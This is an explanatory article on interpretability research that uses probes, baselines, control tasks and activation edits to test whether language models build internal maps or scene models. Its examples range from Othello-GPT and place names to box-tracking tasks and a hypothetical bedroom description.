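| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

*R² values for probes from Gurnee and Tegmark, with floors from Garg. 7B and 70B are the sizes of the models, in billions of parameters.*

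Spelling predicts location surprisingly well, partly because some names include it, such as "Iowa's Dallas County". But the spelling of "Caspian Sea" doesn't give its coordinates, and a network can learn roughly where the sea is from the many texts that mention it. For places in the world and United States datasets, the probes closed most of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score.

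The New York City place names contain clues such as boroughs and numbers, while many of the places are schools, churches and housing blocks that few people write about. The larger model's score of 0.36 is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37), and the smaller model's is below it. Because the larger model did better, Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of cities, but it may only have been better at using clues in the names.

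Gurnee and Tegmark's own results support this. For each place, they measured how often the probe's predictions for other places were closer to its true location than the prediction for the place itself. Random predictions would give 50 per cent. With the 70B model, the figure for New York was 26 per cent when the probe's training data included places from the same borough, but 43 per cent when they left that borough out. The probe had therefore learned very little that carried over to a borough it hadn't been trained on.

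Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the world map has a weakness too. The activations might record only which country a place is in, and the probe could learn where the countries are from the coordinates in its training data. The map would then be in the probe instead of the network.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that the country a place is in accounts for most of the variation in location. Guessing the average location of places in the right country gives an R² of about 0.96, higher than any of the probes achieved. Within countries, the probe on Llama-2-7B ordered places poorly from north to south (a correlation of 0.35) and from east to west (0.23).

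Barenholtz also tested a much richer baseline, a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article computed from the words near links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. These vectors reached 0.79, compared with 0.89 to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. Using 0.79 as the floor would lower the model's normalised score from 0.70 to about 0.5.

The spelling floor is still useful, because the two floors measure different things. The Wikipedia vectors contain much outside knowledge, and Barenholtz matched each one to the correct place in advance. Comparing the network with them tests whether it has learned more than which words tend to go with a place. The spelling floor tests whether it has learned more than the name reveals, which is closer to what a tester needs for a user's bedroom. The bedroom has no Wikipedia article, so the user's description is the only source for its layout.

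### Checking how much the probe does itself

The normalised score doesn't rule out Mitchell's worry that a powerful probe might work out the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this by testing how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of an older language network called ELMo. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels. "Cat" might be labelled an adverb wherever it appeared, so the probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label.

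A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about the network.

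Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are unlike real language because the best way to do them is pure memorisation. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74 per cent on arbitrary labels. Selectivity would have ranked it worst of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

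Arbitrary labels also can't show whether a probe is following instructions that the network has merely stored. Jin and Rinard designed a control for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). They trained a network on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around an 8×8 grid. Each program came with five examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but not the steps in between. The trained network wrote correct programs for 92.4 per cent of new tasks. Probes could also partly recover the robot's position and direction, and whether it was facing an obstacle, midway through a program.

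But the activations might have contained only the starting grid and the instructions, and the probe might have learned to carry them out. To test this, Jin and Rinard swapped the meanings of "turn right" and "turn left", recalculated where the robot would have gone, and trained a new probe to predict the new positions from the original activations. If the activations held only the grid and the instructions, the new probe should have done as well as the old one, because the new meanings are no harder to follow.

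| Meaning of the instructions | Linear probe | Probe with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2 | 82.3 |
| Left and right exchanged | 57.3 | 80.6 |
| All five instructions reassigned | 53.1 | 76.1 |

*Average accuracy for the robot's current state, in per cent, from Jin and Rinard.*

The new probes did worse, so the original probes' success came partly from what the network had computed. But the drops were modest, especially for the more powerful probe. Exchanging left and right may understate how much the network had computed, because a probe that can read the robot's real path can mirror it fairly easily. Reassigning all five instructions may overstate it, because four of them then turn the robot instead of two, which could make its direction harder to predict from any record.

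### The desk by the window

In the bedroom example, suppose the tester writes thousands of descriptions with the bed, bookcase, window and door in every possible arrangement around the user. At the end of each one, the user turns left, right or all the way round, equally often. The tester could train a probe to predict where the bed was before the turn or where it is afterwards.

Before the turn, the floor is almost as high as the ceiling. A classifier that looks for phrases like "bed on my right" might score 0.99 out of a possible 1. A probe that scored 0.995 would then have a normalised score of 0.5, and one that scored 0.985 would have −0.5, though the first would get only one more description right in every hundred.

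After the turn, the bed is always on a different side, so knowing the original side only rules that side out and leaves a one-in-three guess. A linear classifier that counts phrases will also score about 0.33, because the effect of "turn right" depends on where the bed was. If the probe scores 0.90, its normalised score is

(0.90 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.85

That range would disappear if the tester used a more flexible classifier. There are only 12 combinations of original side and turn, and decision trees could learn the answer to each one, which would raise the floor to 1. A test with one turn can therefore rule out copying but not a memorised table. To rule out the table, the tester could use several turns in a row, move some furniture between them, and test on longer sequences than those in the training data.

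Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) ran the closest published experiment in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probing networks that had read text adventures set in rooms full of objects. For 96.9 per cent of objects and pairs of objects, a probe on the T5 network got everything right. Always guessing each one's most common state scored 81.8 per cent, so the probe closed about 83 per cent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

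For the control task, the tester assigns an arbitrary side to each combination of arrangement and turn. Four objects can stand around the user in 24 ways, which makes 72 combinations with the three turns. If a probe scores 0.90 on the real sides and 0.35 on the arbitrary ones, it probably didn't memorise its answers. If it scores 0.88 on the arbitrary ones, it could have memorised the real ones too. Even a linear probe might memorise 72 combinations, since a layer's activations can contain thousands of numbers, so the tester should add more objects.

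Altering the meaning of the turns takes more care than it did with the robot. If the user only ever made a single quarter turn, swapping left and right would be a mistake, because the altered answer would always be the opposite of the real one. A probe could find the real answer in the activations and reverse it. For example, if a right turn puts the bed ahead of the user and the window on the right, a left turn puts the bed behind and the window on the left.

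Swapping the meanings of "turn right" and "turn round" while leaving "turn left" alone works better. In the original bedroom, "I turn right" would then put the bed on the left instead of ahead. No single relabelling of the real sides gives the altered ones for all three turns. If the activations contain only the description, a new probe should learn the altered sides as easily as the real ones. If the probe does clearly worse on the altered sides, the network had probably computed at least part of the turn.

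### Choosing the floor, and what the score can't test

The normalised score depends on which features the researcher counts as simple. Garg's nonlinear colour probe recovered 72 per cent of the range above the weakest Othello floor but 45 per cent of the range above the strongest. Garg recommends choosing the features before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several floors, each using more features than the last. For the bedroom, the floors could use the most common side, the bed's original side, and the original side together with the turn.

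The floor and ceiling estimates can also be wrong. A weak classifier may miss clues in the text, which makes the floor too low and the probe look better than it should. When Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling, as with the place names, the calculation used 1, which lowers any positive normalised score.

A network may still represent a trait even if a probe predicts it no better than the wording alone does. Garg found that wording alone could predict users' age, gender, education and social status about as well as published probes did, but the conversations had been written to reveal those traits. By contrast, published probes for telling true statements from false ones did far better than wording alone in some tests on new kinds of statement.

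None of these methods tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard says the robot experiments were not designed to answer that question. In Othello-GPT, changing the board recorded inside the network does change the moves it predicts. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one where probes could read the whole board correctly. In those positions, it may have predicted moves without using the complete board.

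## Decoding a described room from activations

Before training a probe on room descriptions, a researcher must decide how to design the scenes, which token and layer to read, and which rooms to hold out for testing. Getting any of these choices wrong can produce a high score that isn't evidence of a scene model.

### Setting up a probing study

A program can write thousands of bedroom descriptions by filling a template with random furniture in random positions, and record those positions as the labels. The positions have to be random because the probe could otherwise learn that pictures usually hang above beds and predict where they are without using the rest of the description.

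A probe for an object's location has to read a token that comes after the location is stated. In "the bed is on my right", a chat model processes "bed" before "right", so the activations at "bed" can't yet encode where the bed is. The probe can read the last token of the description or the word "bed" in the question that follows.

Each layer has its own activations, so researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer they compare. A probe on an early layer may detect little more than the words, while one near the end may detect the answer the model is about to give. If researchers try 28 layers and report the best test score, part of that score will be luck. They should choose the layer using one set of rooms and report the score on another.

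The test rooms should contain furniture that the probe never saw in training. A probe trained on beds and desks can succeed with wardrobes only if the network represents position in a similar way for different objects. Holding out whole layouts, such as every room with the bed behind the user and the window on the left, also makes it harder for the probe to memorise combinations. The last step is to compare the result with the baseline.

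### Six relations in a small Llama model

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, followed most of these steps with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used 60 household objects (their list has 61 entries, but "lamp" appears twice) and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind). They combined these using a template to make sentences like "The mug is to the left of the lamp." They held out a tenth of the objects for testing and read the activations at the last token before the full stop.

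Linear probes identified the relation with almost perfect accuracy at layers 8, 16 and 24 of the model's 28. Nonlinear probes did no better. However, every sentence contains its own label, so a program that searches for the word "left" would also get everything right, including sentences about new objects. The probes could not have beaten that baseline. Garg points out that calculating a baseline requires only the inputs, labels and split, and here anyone can do it by hand.

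The results about geometry are more interesting because a word search has no geometry. A linear probe finds the direction in the activations that best indicates each relation. If the network arranged these directions like directions in a room, "left" would point opposite to "right" and at right angles to "above", and adding "above" and "left" would give "diagonally above and left".

Tehenan and colleagues measured this with the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

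cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The researchers first calculated it on the full 3,072-dimensional activations. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and repeated the calculation using only two or three of those directions.

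| Comparison | Full activations | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Above and below, Llama 3B | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Left and right, Llama 3B | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| In front and behind, Llama 3B | 0.11 | 0.995 |
| Above and below, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Left and right, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Sums and diagonals in a plane, average of 4 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Sums and diagonals in three dimensions, average of 12 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

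*Cosines from Tehenan and colleagues, at layer 24 for Llama and layer 20 for Qwen. The three-dimensional averages come from their individual results.*

The figures for opposite relations are positive, presumably because Tehenan and colleagues reversed one vector in each pair, which would make 1 mean exactly opposite. They conclude that the model has a basic spatial world model. Steering the model along these directions also usually changed which relation it named.

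### How much the projection explains

The projection is responsible for much of the neat geometry. Suppose the vectors for above, below, left and right have nothing to do with one another, except that above and below are very slightly opposed, with a true cosine of −0.01, and so are left and right. The vectors then vary most along two directions, "above minus below" and "left minus right". Projected onto these two directions, they become

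above = (s, 0), below = (−s, 0), left = (0, s), right = (0, −s)

where s is the same length for all four. The opposites are now perfect, and so are the right angles, although the original vectors were almost unrelated. The cosine of 0.995 for "in front" and "behind" is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them as opposites, because before the projection they were nearly at right angles. The same goes for both pairs in Qwen.

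The unprojected figures are a better guide. They show that left and right point in nearly opposite directions in the Llama model, and the 0.96 doesn't depend on the projection. Above and below are only partly opposed.

Tehenan and colleagues also report that three dimensions capture nearly all the variation among the probe vectors. If they used only four vectors, one for each spatial relation in the plane, this result was guaranteed, because any four points fit in a three-dimensional space.

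The match between sums and diagonals is too close to be luck. All four diagonals came within 8.4 degrees of their sums, and two random directions in a plane would come that close only about one time in 20. But each diagonal relation combines the words for two simple ones, as in "above and left". If the activations contain a trace of each word, the traces will add up this way whether or not the model has worked out where anything is. The projection also removes everything outside the plane. In the full activations, the average cosine is 0.40, so the sum accounts for only about 16 per cent of the diagonal vector's squared length.

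It is similarly unclear whether the activations represent where the objects are. Tehenan and colleagues sorted projected activations into clusters, and 77.5 per cent fell into a cluster dominated by the correct relation. They also found that the second object's position mirrored the first's. A floor plan would require this mirroring, but relabelling the relation word would also produce it, because each sentence gives only one relation and the lamp is to the right of the mug exactly when the sentence contains "left".

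This is good evidence that the Llama model organises some spatial words by meaning. Such organisation would help a network build a scene model, but it isn't a record of a particular room. A stronger study would ask questions whose answer isn't the relation word used in the description, such as where the bed is after the user has turned. Tehenan and colleagues did not study movement.

### Chests, keys and beakers

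Earlier probes on text adventures had a harder task, because they looked for facts that the text only implies. If the player takes a key out of a chest, for example, the chest is empty afterwards, even if this is never written. Li, Nye and Andreas tested whether two language models from 2019, BART and T5, kept track of such consequences. They trained the models further on 4,000 game sessions from 79 generated worlds and used 500 sessions from 9 worlds for evaluation.

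Each probe received a statement such as "the chest is open", together with the activations at the words for the chest, and labelled the statement true, false or unknown. The "unknown" label was necessary because the player might not have explored everything. Only about half of the players' actions shared any words with the statements they affected, so copying words couldn't explain all of the probes' success.

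The T5 probe was highly accurate on single objects, but it got every fact right in only 53.8 per cent of the game states. A baseline that assumed nothing had changed since the start got 9.7 per cent of the states entirely right, and one that always guessed each object's most common state got 1.8 per cent. On the separate task of tracking coloured liquids in beakers, the probe recovered the whole state only 14.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for both baselines.

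Most of this ability came from the models' original training on ordinary text. A probe on T5 with no training on the games still identified the state of individual objects correctly 94.3 per cent of the time. A probe on a network trained only on the games got 81.2 per cent, slightly worse than guessing the most common state.

Li, Nye and Andreas also tested which words' activations held the information. They could read a beaker's final contents from the activations for the words that first described it, but hardly at all from those for other beakers. In the text adventures, the difference was small. Reading the state of the chest from mentions of another object, such as the key, lowered the T5 probe's score by only 1.4 percentage points. This may be because information about a game scene was spread across many words.

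The probed encoders of T5 and BART read the whole passage in both directions, so their activations for "the first beaker has two green" can reflect that someone later emptied the beaker. A chat model computes its activations for that description before it reaches the instruction to empty the beaker, so they can't store the final contents. The games also used the same room layout every time, so the study is evidence about tracking objects, not floor plans.

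*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) retested the beaker result using the language model's own predictions instead of a probe, and reached the opposite conclusion. Training the model on explicit descriptions of the state as well as the instructions significantly improved its predictions. A probe may therefore find a record that the model barely uses. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites more recent work by Lepori and colleagues, who argue that the representations a model forms from its context may not be accessible when it makes later predictions.

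Andreas has since given a modest description of the probe results, in which the model keeps the most recent text about each object, along with what that text implies, and the probe checks whether a particular thing has been said about the object. That would be enough to track whether a chest is open or closed. To track a bedroom, the model would also have to work out what each sentence implies about everything else in the room.

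### Joining objects to places

A network could represent "bed", "bookcase", "left" and "right" without representing which piece of furniture is on which side. Matching each piece to its side requires what researchers call binding, which they have studied mostly with people and their attributes.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, wrote passages about two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. They used probes to detect the individual words in the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a chat model based on Llama 2. The name probe compared an activation with a vector for each name, which was the average activation for that name minus the average for all names. It returned nothing if no vector matched well enough. The probes for countries, occupations and foods worked the same way. All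 the probes used activations from layer 20 of 40, which the researchers chose by estimating how much each layer and token contributed to the model's knowledge of these words.

Feng and colleagues then worked out which words belonged together. They found a small set of directions in which the activations for "Greg" resembled those for "nurse" if the passage said that Greg was a nurse, but not if someone else was. For each country, job or food, they picked the name that matched best in these directions. This gave a list of facts such as "Greg works as a nurse".

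They trained the probes on simple templates, then tested them on passages that GPT-3.5 had rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish. They scored the list of facts with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = facts both listed and true / facts either listed or true

Suppose there are four true statements about a bedroom, and the probes list three of them plus a false one. The index is 3/5, or 0.6, because three of the five different statements are both true and listed by the probes. Across their datasets, Feng and colleagues' probes came within 10 per cent of the score they got by asking the model. The probes were also more faithful to the passage than the model's answers in three situations designed to mislead it: malicious instructions in the prompt, a hidden trigger planted in training, and gender stereotypes about jobs.

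The design would apply fairly directly to a bedroom, with one probe for furniture, another for sides, and a test of which piece of furniture is on which side. It would still be a poor test of whether the model had rotated the room internally, because the passages in the original study described no changes.

A later paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), examines how the network finds the right fact to answer a question, using stories in which Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. Llama-3-70B gives each character, object and drink a marker for its order in the text. When asked about Bob and the jar, the network uses the matching marker to retrieve "beer".

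*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found a more table-like arrangement in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. In a small part of the activations, a fact's position depended on the entity it was about and the relation it described. For example, a table of countries might have one column for "designed in" and another for "exported to".

A network could use markers like these to link the bed with "right" without representing the room's layout. The markers don't imply that left is opposite right, or that a quarter turn to the right would put the bed straight ahead. A network that answers the user's first question this way has something closer to a look-up table of what the user said than to a map of the room.

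### What happens when something moves

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the network updates its list when objects are moved, using seven boxes and 100 possible objects. A typical passage listed each box's contents, gave instructions to put, remove or move objects, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

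They trained two kinds of linear probe on CodeLlama-13B at that last "the". The first predicted which box each object was in, which would require a record of all seven boxes. For objects mentioned in the passage, its accuracy never reached 30 per cent, where chance was about 12 per cent. The second predicted only whether an object was in the box the model was being asked about, and its accuracy reached nearly 90 per cent, where chance was about 50 per cent.

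The network had therefore worked out the contents of Box 1, but a linear probe couldn't read the contents of the other boxes. The researchers also couldn't decode the updated contents of the affected boxes from the activations at the instructions themselves. The network didn't go through the changes one at a time from layer to layer. It seems to have gathered the relevant information all at once when the question made clear which box mattered.

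Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion about swaps in four Gemma and Llama models. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and an instruction swaps them. A running record would now pair R with the sock. Instead, the models mostly left the original pairs alone and redirected the search when a question came. If i and j are the markers of the swapped boxes, a question about marker k looks up

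ρ(k) = j if k = i, i if k = j, and k otherwise

They traced this by copying activations from one version of a passage into another and checking how the answer changed. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention in the passage to the answer. The redirection mostly took effect just before the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, were enough to answer correctly 89 per cent of the time. Random sets of 38 heads gave 34 per cent accuracy, about the same as guessing among three boxes.

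Suppose the user describing the bedroom writes, "I swap the bed and the bookcase." If a chat model works like these models, a probe at the full stop may not detect the new arrangement, while a probe at the end of "The bed is now on my" may easily decode the correct side. A researcher who probed only the full stop would wrongly conclude that the network had lost track of the furniture, and one who probed only the unfinished sentence might wrongly conclude that it had stored a complete updated layout.

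Tang and colleagues suspect that one reason their models didn't keep a running record is that each instruction named the object it affected, which made the instruction easy to find later. An instruction to turn could work differently from an instruction to swap, because it changes which side every object is on without naming any of them.

Tang and colleagues also found that CodeLlama uses a shortcut to handle removals. It seems to mark the object itself as removed, whichever box the instruction mentions. This works as long as each object appears in only one box, as in the standard version of the test. They predicted that the shortcut would fail in three other situations and tested each one.

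| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an object from a box it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object; remove one of them | 56% | 27% |
| Remove an object, then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

*How often the model wrongly treated the object as gone, from Tang and colleagues.*

A user could run a version of this test by telling a model that there is a pillow on the bed and another on the chair, saying that the one on the chair has been removed, and asking what is on the bed. A model with an accurate record of the room would still have a pillow on the bed. The larger model made fewer of these mistakes, and both are much less capable than current chat models, so the error rates may be much lower now.

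A model can answer well without keeping a running record of the situation. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested models on natural stories, including versions with made-up words and improbable objects. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest models did better than people. Both people and models did worse as the situation became more complicated.

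### Changing one word in a conversation

Most of these passages list facts, which is not how people usually mention their homes. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2026) instead uses conversations from two existing collections, GRICE and CICERO. In one GRICE exchange, a speaker asks whether someone left oranges in the garage and is told that the watermelons are there. The listener has to infer that the oranges probably aren't.

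The researchers made small changes to such conversations, for example by swapping the fruits, adding a "not", or changing "all" to "some". They then asked yes-or-no questions about the original and altered versions. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered 79 per cent of the original questions correctly and 74 per cent of the altered ones. But it answered correctly for every version of a conversation only 49 per cent of the time, which tied for the best result among the ten models.

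That measure is strict, because a model that was right 75 per cent of the time, with randomly scattered mistakes, would get five versions in a row right only 24 per cent of the time. Phi's mistakes must have been concentrated in certain conversations. Several models also strongly preferred one answer. Llama-3.2-1B was right on 96 per cent of questions whose answer was "no" and 11 per cent of those whose answer was "yes", as a model would be if it said "no" to almost everything.

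Vashistha and colleagues switched off part of one layer at a time, and for seven layers of Phi-3.5-mini this made the answers more accurate. They suspect these layers contribute shortcuts or misleading signals. The study is evidence that small models' answers about a described home can be fragile. But the researchers didn't train probes to read the fruits' locations, so the study doesn't show whether the internal record is wrong or the model fails to use a correct one.

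### Keeping only what the task needs

A probe may also fail to find a fact because the network's task didn't require keeping it. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, distinguish a full record of the world from one that keeps only what a task requires. Someone who only has to say how many objects are in each box can forget which objects they are, but then can't say what happens when someone moves the key.

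They borrow a definition from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to choose actions. Let s be a state of the world and φ(s) a simplified version of it. The simplest version that still supports perfect decisions has to satisfy

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies π*(s₁) = π*(s₂)

where π* gives the best next action. Two rooms may look identical in this simplified record if the same action is best in both. A fuller record must also preserve what each possible action would lead to, so that the network could predict the room after any of them.

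To separate a full record of the described scene from the information needed for the next move, researchers designed a task in which a model moves objects between containers to reach a given arrangement. The full record includes the contents of every container. For the next move, the model only needs to know which object to handle and whether to go left, go right or stay. The researchers then trained probes to decode both kinds of information from the activations of Llama, Mistral, Phi and Pythia models.

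Models that could do the object-arranging task tended to keep the information that guided their actions and lose the full arrangement. Further training on the task strengthened this tendency. With that training, Llama 2 13B went from solving 3 per cent of problems in one version of the task to solving 88 per cent, without keeping a complete picture of where all the objects were. Models that performed near chance kept neither kind of information well.

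Li, Cao and Cheung think this could reconcile the conflicting results of earlier probing studies. In Othello, predicting the legal moves requires most of the board state, so a full record of the board and a task-specific one are almost the same. Finding the board state in Othello-GPT therefore isn't evidence that a language model would record a whole room when the user has asked about one corner of it.

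If a user describes a bedroom and asks where a second desk would fit, the answer depends on free wall space but may not depend on whether the bookcase is on the left or the right. A researcher should therefore try to decode each fact from the activations both after a question that requires it and after one that doesn't. If the bookcase's position can be decoded only after a question that requires it, the network is representing the part of the room needed for the answer.

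### From described rooms to invented ones

In these studies of surroundings described in text, researchers have decoded a relation named in a sentence, the state of objects in a text adventure, which attributes go with which person, and the contents of a box that someone asks about. In none of these studies did they decode the complete layout of a user's room after the user had turned round. There is good evidence that language models keep organised information about what a text describes, but much weaker evidence that they maintain an up-to-date floor plan.

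None of them tried to decode an invented room before the model described it, either. The closest result comes from Dong and colleagues (2025). *From Tokens to States* cites their work as evidence that activations from the prompt encode general attributes of the whole coming response. But those activations could encode that a response will be chatty and personal without encoding which objects the model will say are on its desk.

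An invented room also makes it harder to know what to look for. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that probes like Feng and colleagues' can't discover facts that nobody anticipated. A probe with vectors for green, white, black and brass lamps would miss a candle. Labelling is also a problem, because the labels can only come from what the model goes on to write. If the model describes a green lamp in 40 per cent of reruns and each other colour less often, a probe on the activations from before the question can't be right more than 40 per cent of the time, because those activations are the same in every rerun.

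## Changing the internal scene and checking what follows

A probe may find the bed's position in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it to answer the user's question, because the residual stream can hold information that the network no longer uses or never used. To find out whether the network uses the position, a researcher has to change it in the activations and see whether the answers change to match.

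Researchers can try to change the internal scene with steering, which adds a vector to the network's activations, or with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. To patch the bedroom example, a researcher writes two descriptions that differ only in which side the bed and the bookcase are on. They run the network on the second description and save its activations at the word "bed" in one layer. They then run it on the first description, replace the original activations at that point with the saved ones, and run the remaining layers. If the answer to "Which side is the bed on?" changes from right to left, the copied activations held something the network uses to answer.

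The information in copied activations depends on where the researcher copied them from. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, asked models questions such as whether a blue square was to the left or right of a green triangle, and copied activations between scenes in which the two objects had swapped places. When the scenes were described in text, copying in early layers worked best at the objects' names in the description, in middle layers at their names in the question, and in late layers at the final token. A copy made at the final token may therefore carry over only the answer "left", not the objects' positions.

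### Othello boards that no game reaches

Othello-GPT, the small network trained on lists of moves, is a good subject for these edits because it never outputs the colour of a disc. It outputs moves, and whether a move is legal depends on the discs along several lines. Li and colleagues, who trained the network, picked one square in a partly played game and changed its disc, for example from white to black, in the activations only. They adjusted the activations x in small steps until their probe read the altered board B′:

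x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far it is from B′, and α sets the size of each step.

Editing one layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers can bring back information about the original board from earlier tokens. In one example, a disc whose colour was changed at the fifth layer reverted at the next. The researchers therefore edited one layer's output, ran the next layer, edited its output too, and continued through the final layer.

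The researchers compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The predictions averaged about 2.7 errors without the edit, because they still fitted the old board, and 0.12 with it.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
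| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Undo a flip from the latest move by subtracting a vector | 1.69 | 0.49 |

*Average errors per board. The first two rows come from Li and colleagues, with 1,000 boards each, and the others from Nanda and colleagues.*

The unreachable boards are the most persuasive evidence because no legal game leads to them, so the network can't have learned from a game which moves are legal in the whole position. But small parts of these boards would still resemble positions from real games, and a network that combined many local rules might also predict the right moves. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell accepts that the edits show the network using its record of the board, but doubts that the record is abstract enough to adapt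 to, say, a 10×10 board.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit, adding the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. They also tested positions late in the game, where the network often identifies the legal moves before probes can read the whole board. The edits still worked, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network's internal board affected its moves even then. They suspect that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves and combines them.

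Li and colleagues also tested which squares mattered for a particular move by editing each square in the network's internal board in turn and measuring how much less likely the move became. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the one trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as they would for a player with a strategy. The same method could be applied to a described room, where moving the bookcase in the model's internal scene should change its answers about the bookcase but not about the door.

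### Moving an object or promoting a word

A chat model's answer about a room is often the same word that describes the position, which makes an edit harder to interpret than in Othello. Tehenan and colleagues added the directions they had found for six spatial relations in Llama-3.2-3B, one at a time, to the activations at the final token, just before the model began its answer. They asked the model which direction an object was in, and counted an edit as successful if the answer contained the intended word.

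Of the 600 trials, 446 (74 per cent) succeeded. Each direction had 100 trials. All of them succeeded for above, below and left, compared with 79 for right, 62 for in front and only 5 for behind.

The added vector might have moved the object in an internal layout that the model used to work out its answer, or it might only have made the word "left" more likely to come next. Both would produce the same answer to the only question the researchers asked. Their results support the claim that these directions affect which spatial word the model produces, but don't show that the model would have treated the object as being somewhere else. The researchers also don't report a control with a random vector of the same size.

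Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" was hard to steer because it is several words long, which fits the idea that the vectors were promoting words. Phrase length doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, failed 95 times. The projection they used may partly explain those failures, because it made "in front" and "behind" look much more like opposites than they were. Pushing the model away from "in front" might therefore have done little to promote "behind".

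Song and colleagues ran a better-designed version of this experiment. They estimated a vector for each location by averaging the activations for many objects in that place. They added the difference between two locations' vectors to the activations at the objects' names in the question, well before the answer. Because they shifted the two objects in opposite directions, any simple push towards the word "left" or "right" should have partly cancelled out.

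At the most responsive layer, this intervention switched 47, 65 and 46 per cent of the answers in three text-only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Random vectors of the same size and vectors calculated from shuffled location labels had much less effect. This is good evidence that the models use information about location, and not only a tendency to say a particular word. But the researchers tested only direct questions about which of two objects was to the left or above.

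The related 2024 study *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* edited Llama 2 along a direction that records the order in which items appear, to change which item the model put in which place. It too tested the model's direct answer about where the items were.

### Swapping the bed and the bookcase

Changing a model's activations might move an object in its internal scene or only make a word more likely. To tell which happened, a researcher needs to ask questions whose answers aren't in the description. In the bedroom example, the user faces the window, with the bookcase on the left, the bed on the right and the door behind. The researcher uses many other rooms to estimate the difference between the activations for furniture on the left and on the right. To try to swap the bed and the bookcase, they add this difference to the activations for the bed and subtract it from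 those for the bookcase, leaving the text unchanged. The description should name the side before the furniture, as in "on my right is the bed", so that the activations at "bed" can reflect the side.

The researcher then asks each question in a separate copy of the conversation.

| Question | Without the edit | If the edit only promotes "left" | If the bed and bookcase have swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
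| Which side is the bed on? | Right | Left | Left |
| I turn to face the door. Which side is the bed on? | Left | Left | Right |
| I turn left. Where is the bed? | Behind | Left | Ahead |
| I turn left and walk forward. What do I reach first? | Bookcase | Bookcase | Bed |
| Where is the door now? | Behind | Behind or left | Behind |

The second question is the most useful because the two explanations predict opposite answers. An edit that promoted the word "left" would only reinforce the answer the model was already going to give. The question about walking is useful for a different reason, which is that its answer is an object rather than a side. But a model could answer it by looking up what is on the user's left, so it needs only a correct list of what is where, not a layout that the network can rotate.

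The researcher should use only rooms for which the unedited model answers every question correctly. They should also swap the furniture in the written description and ask the questions again, because a model that is bad at turns would fail the derived questions regardless of the edit. But rewriting the text can't replace the internal edit. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) changed the positions in a model's own written statements while it was drawing a picture, and described this as a test of behaviour, not mechanism.

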